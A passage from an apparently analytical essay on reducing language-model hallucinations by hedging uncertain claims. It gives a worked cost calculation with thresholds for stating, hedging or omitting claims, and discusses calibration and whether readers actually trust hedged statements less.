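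They propose that models express uncertainty instead of withholding every doubtful answer. They redefine a hallucination as an error stated with confidence, so a wrong answer with a suitable caveat no longer counts as one. Suppose each answer in a group has a 60% chance of being right. Abstaining on all of them avoids the errors but loses the correct answers too, whereas hedging keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that any answer in the group may be wrong.

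A false statement that a reader believes is still harmful under the redefinition, but the cost rule can account for hedging. In the medicine-label example, a plain fabrication costs 5 and an omission costs 1. Suppose that a false but hedged statement costs 1, because the reader usually checks it, and that a true but hedged one costs 0.3, for the trouble of checking. The model should then state an item plainly when p is above 93%, hedge between 59% and 93%, and omit it below 59%. It would mention 59% of the items present instead of 36%. Per 1,000 items, it would make about 1 plain fabrication and 23 hedged ones, and the total cost would fall from 154 to 134. Hedging therefore recovers only part of the lost usefulness.

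Hedging has this benefit only if the hedges reflect the model's confidence in each claim. If a model adds "possibly" to everything, the reader can't tell which claims are doubtful. Yona and colleagues report that current models typically sound confident even when they would give a different answer if asked again. Ordinary training examples cannot easily correct this, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows, and that changes during training. Hedging also doesn't help with errors the model makes with high confidence.

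A model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the whole response. For a photograph of a medicine bottle, it could state the name plainly and say that the dosage is hard to read. This is one reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers.

The calculation also depends on readers treating hedged statements differently from unhedged ones. In the experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, stressing that captions might be wrong reduced trust in mismatched ones only slightly. If readers act on "probably 100 mg" as readily as on "100 mg", a false hedged statement carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, and the model should not hedge. An operator can test this by showing readers the same statements with and without the hedge and counting how many check before acting.
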